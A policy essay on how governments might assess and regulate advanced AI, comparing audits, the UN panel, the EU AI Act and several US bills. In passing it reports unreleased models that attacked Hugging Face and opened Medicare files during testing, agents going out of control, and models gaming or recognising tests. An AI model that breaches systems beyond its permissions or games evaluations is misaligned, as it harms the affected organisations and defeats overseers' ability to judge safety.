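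The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is a weaker form of external auditing, because the companies choose the auditors themselves and no public body licenses them. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them.

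Even a strict verifier looks at one developer at a time, so it cannot measure AI's effect on the labour market or the total losses from fraud.

### International panels

The broadest assessment of AI now comes from the United Nations. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. The preliminary report covers seven subjects, including the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the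 journalist Maria Ressa.

The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports Ressa as saying that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Consensus among scientists from 37 countries makes it hard to dismiss a finding as one government's propaganda. Requiring consensus also excludes the newest and most disputed evidence. For example, the dispute over whether AI or remote work has reduced junior hiring could appear only as an open question, although a labour ministry would want to know which side had the better data.

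Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the UN panel's role is scientific, not regulatory. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel depends mainly on evidence others have gathered, so international reports will get worse if AI institutes stop publishing. The panel found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. International panels are most useful to these countries, which can read one careful review instead of producing their own.

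### Dividing the work

No existing body has all five qualities, so a government has to combine several. One workable division follows from their records:

| Work | Who could do it | Why | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | AI institute | Specialist testers, and security clearance for sensitive results | Independence from ministers |
| Routine audits of companies' governance and security | Licensed private verifiers, assigned by the government | Many similar audits, and skills that firms already have | A view of society as a whole |
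| Effects within medicine, banking or transport | The regulator of that sector | Legal access and knowledge of the field | Knowledge of the underlying model |
| Figures on use and jobs | Statistical office | Continuous surveys and legal powers to demand answers | Explanations of the causes |
| Annual review of benefits and harms | A technology assessment team within an audit office or academy | Breadth and distance from ministers | Its own laboratories |
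| Checks on all of these bodies | Audit office | Long terms and access to government records | Access to AI companies |

Britain is already dividing the work, mostly by type of threat. Besides the money for the AI Security Institute, the autumn 2026 Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents of AI agents going out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The AI Economics Institute, which would study jobs and industry, got another £23 million, techUK reports. That is less than a fifth of the new money for the security institute, although AI's effect on jobs is one of the main public concerns the Treasury mentioned when announcing the package.

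Dividing the work this way can leave gaps. If the security institute finds that a new model can do most of a paralegal's work, somebody has to tell the economists before their next survey, and the economists have to report which law firms are using it. The annual review team would be well placed to make these connections, but only if the law gave it a right to see the other bodies' findings, including unpublished ones. Companies would also tire of answering the same question from four agencies, so a single office should collect their data and share it with the others.

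A single large agency would avoid these handovers, but one deep budget cut or one compliant director could end the country's whole capacity to assess AI. Under a divided system, an institute that stopped publishing would leave a serious gap in what the public knows about models' capabilities, but the figures on jobs and the reports from hospitals would continue.

Small countries cannot afford all these bodies and do not need them all. A model has much the same abilities in Portugal as in Britain, so Portuguese officials can rely on British tests and international reviews to learn what it can do, as long as these continue to be published. But other countries are unlikely to study how many Portuguese translators have lost work or how Portuguese banks handle cloned voices. A small government should spend most of its assessment budget on such local questions and keep a few specialists who can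 judge the quality of the foreign tests.

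## What an assessment can compel

A regulatory impact assessment informs a decision that officials already have to make: whether to adopt, change or drop a rule. An assessment of advanced AI may not be tied to any such decision. If testers found that a new model could break into well-defended banks, what happened next would depend on how much legal force their finding had.

| Degree of force | What has to happen after a finding | Example outside AI |
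|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | A parliament's technology assessment |
| Publication | The public can read it | Crash-test ratings for cars |
| Duty to respond | Somebody in authority must answer by a deadline | American accident investigators' safety recommendations |
| Condition of release | The product stays off the market until it passes | Approval of a new medicine |
| Power to stop | Officials may halt a product already in use | Grounding an airliner |

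In the United States, an environmental impact statement can force an agency to study a project's harms but not to prevent them. In 1989 the Supreme Court reviewed the Forest Service's decision to allow a ski resort in Washington state, which the agency's own statement predicted would harm a herd of mule deer. A lower court had ruled that the agency needed a full plan for reducing the damage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The agency could have allowed the resort even if it expected the entire herd to be lost, provided that it had studied the loss first.

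Opponents of a project can still sue if the environmental impact statement omits something important, and a judge can hold up the project until the agency adds it. Agencies therefore write partly for judges, which helps explain why statements finished between 2013 and 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies on how much to study, so the threat of a lawsuit now has less force.

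### Publication and audits in the states

A law on this model would let a company release a dangerous AI system as long as it had described the danger. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, is fairly close to that. Large developers must report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Publishing a framework therefore binds the company to it, but the company writes the framework and can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

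California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release, and banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's paper on the later law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a ban on certain dangerous releases in June 2025, but the governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

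Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These compliance audits check whether a company has followed its rules. A developer could pass every year even if its models put thousands of people out of work, because no rule forbids that.

### The accord and the unwritten approval

At the federal level, developers have only made promises. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

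*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. A company can meet this deadline before an auditor has examined anything. If the auditor later finds a serious flaw, the accord gives nobody legal power to make the company fix it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the company misled consumers.

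Approval before release is also formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. But the administration has forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* takes these cases from a letter in which five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable".

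In December Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. No statute requires a developer to obtain approval, but a developer that released a leading model against the administration's wishes would be taking a considerable risk.

This arrangement gives officials the most power while requiring them to explain the least. The assessment is classified, so customers and Congress cannot read it, and a company that reaches a private understanding with officials has no formal decision to challenge in court. A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on independent assessment and on published criteria for which "trusted partners" may join the programme. Criteria for blocking a release would be even more useful.

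### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It first asks the developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert.

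If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, or that denies access to the model, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond before the Commission decides on a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

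The Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models, so the Commission acts after a developer releases a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. However, the Act's broad definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". An assessment that found widespread manipulation of voters could therefore lead to an order, although the Commission would have to trace the harm to a particular model.

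### Three bills in Congress

Three American bills would give findings more force, but none has become law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in early December. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but Obernolte has not joined the revised version.

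All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who judges a model and by what standard.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verifiers | Private verifiers with a federal licence |
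| What they assess | Models, before internal use or release, against federal safety standards | Models, before release | Mainly whether a developer's own framework is adequate |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary may block a model | The regulator must approve each release | The verifier judges the framework, and the Commerce Secretary may issue an emergency order |

Suppose a new model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would see the result before the company's staff started using the model, and the Secretary could block the model for failing a federal standard. Under MONITOR, a private verifier would report the result and the developer would have to wait for approval. Under FRONTIER, the verifier would examine whether the company's framework deals adequately with such results. The release could go ahead unless the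 Secretary found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", the test for an emergency order quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports FRONTIER, sees an advantage in keeping technical standards out of the law, because verifiers can then change their methods as models change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, notes that the government keeps some control because it can revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proves unreliable. But two verifiers could accept frameworks of very different strictness, since no binding federal standard would define what is adequate. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the revised version of FRONTIER adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in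 which AI systems help to build their successors.

The SAFE draft would go furthest on that subject, because the federal AI institute could make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An assessment could then slow the development of later models as well as block the one under test. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar on 30 November, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. His outline also lets the government block unsafe models. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak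 AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face and opened files at Medicare, so an approval required only for release would have come too late. The SAFE draft covers testing before internal use, and a FRONTIER emergency order can also restrict internal use. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test of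 an unreleased model.

### Appeals and starting dates

An agency that can block models needs an appeals process, because tests are sometimes wrong and dangerous models are probably a minority. Suppose an agency tests 60 models a year, three of which are unsafe, and its test catches 80 percent of unsafe models but wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. About eight models would fail each year, and nearly six of them would be safe. If the agency retested every model that failed, and the second test's errors were independent of the first's, only two or three would remain blocked, and about one in four of those would be safe. Retesting would also release roughly one more unsafe model every two years.

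The July version of FRONTIER gives a developer under an emergency order a hearing and an appeal to a court, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under the SAFE draft but does not describe the procedure. In any case, American courts can normally review an agency's final decision and overturn it if it is arbitrary, unless Congress has barred such review.

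Appeals of this kind mostly help the developer. Neighbours of a proposed pipeline can sue over a weak environmental impact statement, but a hospital worried about a newly approved model would have to convince a court that the approval harmed it in particular. Unless the approval and the reasons for it were public, the hospital might not know what to challenge.

Starting dates also differ. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law, by which time companies would probably have replaced their leading models several times. MONITOR and FRONTIER depend on private verifiers, an industry that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, adds that a testing requirement is only as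 strong as the agency's capacity to test. If the agency can test 20 models a year and companies submit 60, it has to let most of them through or delay them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Congress may not pass any of the bills soon. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new regulation.

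### Does force spoil the finding?

One argument against all three bills is that making assessments binding corrupts them. When a result can block a product worth billions, the developer has more reason to train for the test, withhold awkward data and press politicians to intervene. The industry has already objected to milder duties. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the auditing in a June draft bill that preceded FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

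A case from American conservation law supports the critics. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the only known population of a small fish, the snail darter, and the Endangered Species Act forbade that. The ruling depended on biologists' finding that the fish was a separate species, and it blocked the dam for little more than a year before Congress exempted the project from the law in 1979. In 2025 researchers at Yale concluded that the snail darter was not a separate species, and one of them suggested that the wish to protect it had influenced the original classification, which other biologists dispute.

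Drug companies produced better evidence once their sales depended on it. Before 1962 American drug makers had to show only that a product was safe, and they mostly did not run good trials of whether it worked. When the law began to require proof of effectiveness, the Food and Drug Administration also reviewed older drugs, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. AI assessors have faced pressure even under weaker arrangements. METR admitted that fear of losing future access had affected its drafting, and Anthropic kept a new model from Britain's AI institute although the institute could not have blocked its release.

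Schiff and other supporters of binding rules reply that developers will ignore advice. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that too much profit is at stake and that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and cannot regulate anyone, but by its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. That is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that developers will ignore advice. The transport secretary must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days. People suing for damages may not use the board's reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to hide facts from its investigators.

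The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended automatic braking for trains for nearly four decades before Congress required it in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The system cost the railways billions of dollars. Advice seems to work when it is fairly cheap to follow, so it is not a reliable way to stop the release of a leading AI model.

The quality of the tests should also limit what they can compel. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. This is a bigger problem for licensing than for a power to stop releases. An official who blocks a model can point to an attack it completed, while an official who approves one must rely on attacks it failed to complete, perhaps because its budget was too small or it recognised the test. A licence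 may therefore reassure customers more than the evidence justifies. It would be safer for a failed test to trigger a short hold and a retest, and for a pass to mean only that testers found no reason to stop the release.

Congress could also require testing without giving the results any binding force. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before they could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme's main purpose, as stated in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Such a programme would solve the problem of access and leave developers with less to gain from gaming the tests, but legislators would not have to act on the results.

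The three newer bills focus on catastrophic risk and dangerous behaviour by models, so they would not require any action if an annual review found falling wages or rising fraud. An order to a single developer would not fix those problems, because many systems together cause them. A duty on the government to respond to the review would suit these problems better. Since 2008, British law has required the government to answer its independent climate advisers' yearly progress report by a fixed date. The law could require ministers to answer an AI review in the same way, accepting each recommendation or explaining why not. Their answers might be poor, but legislators could quote them back to ministers if the next review made the same finding.
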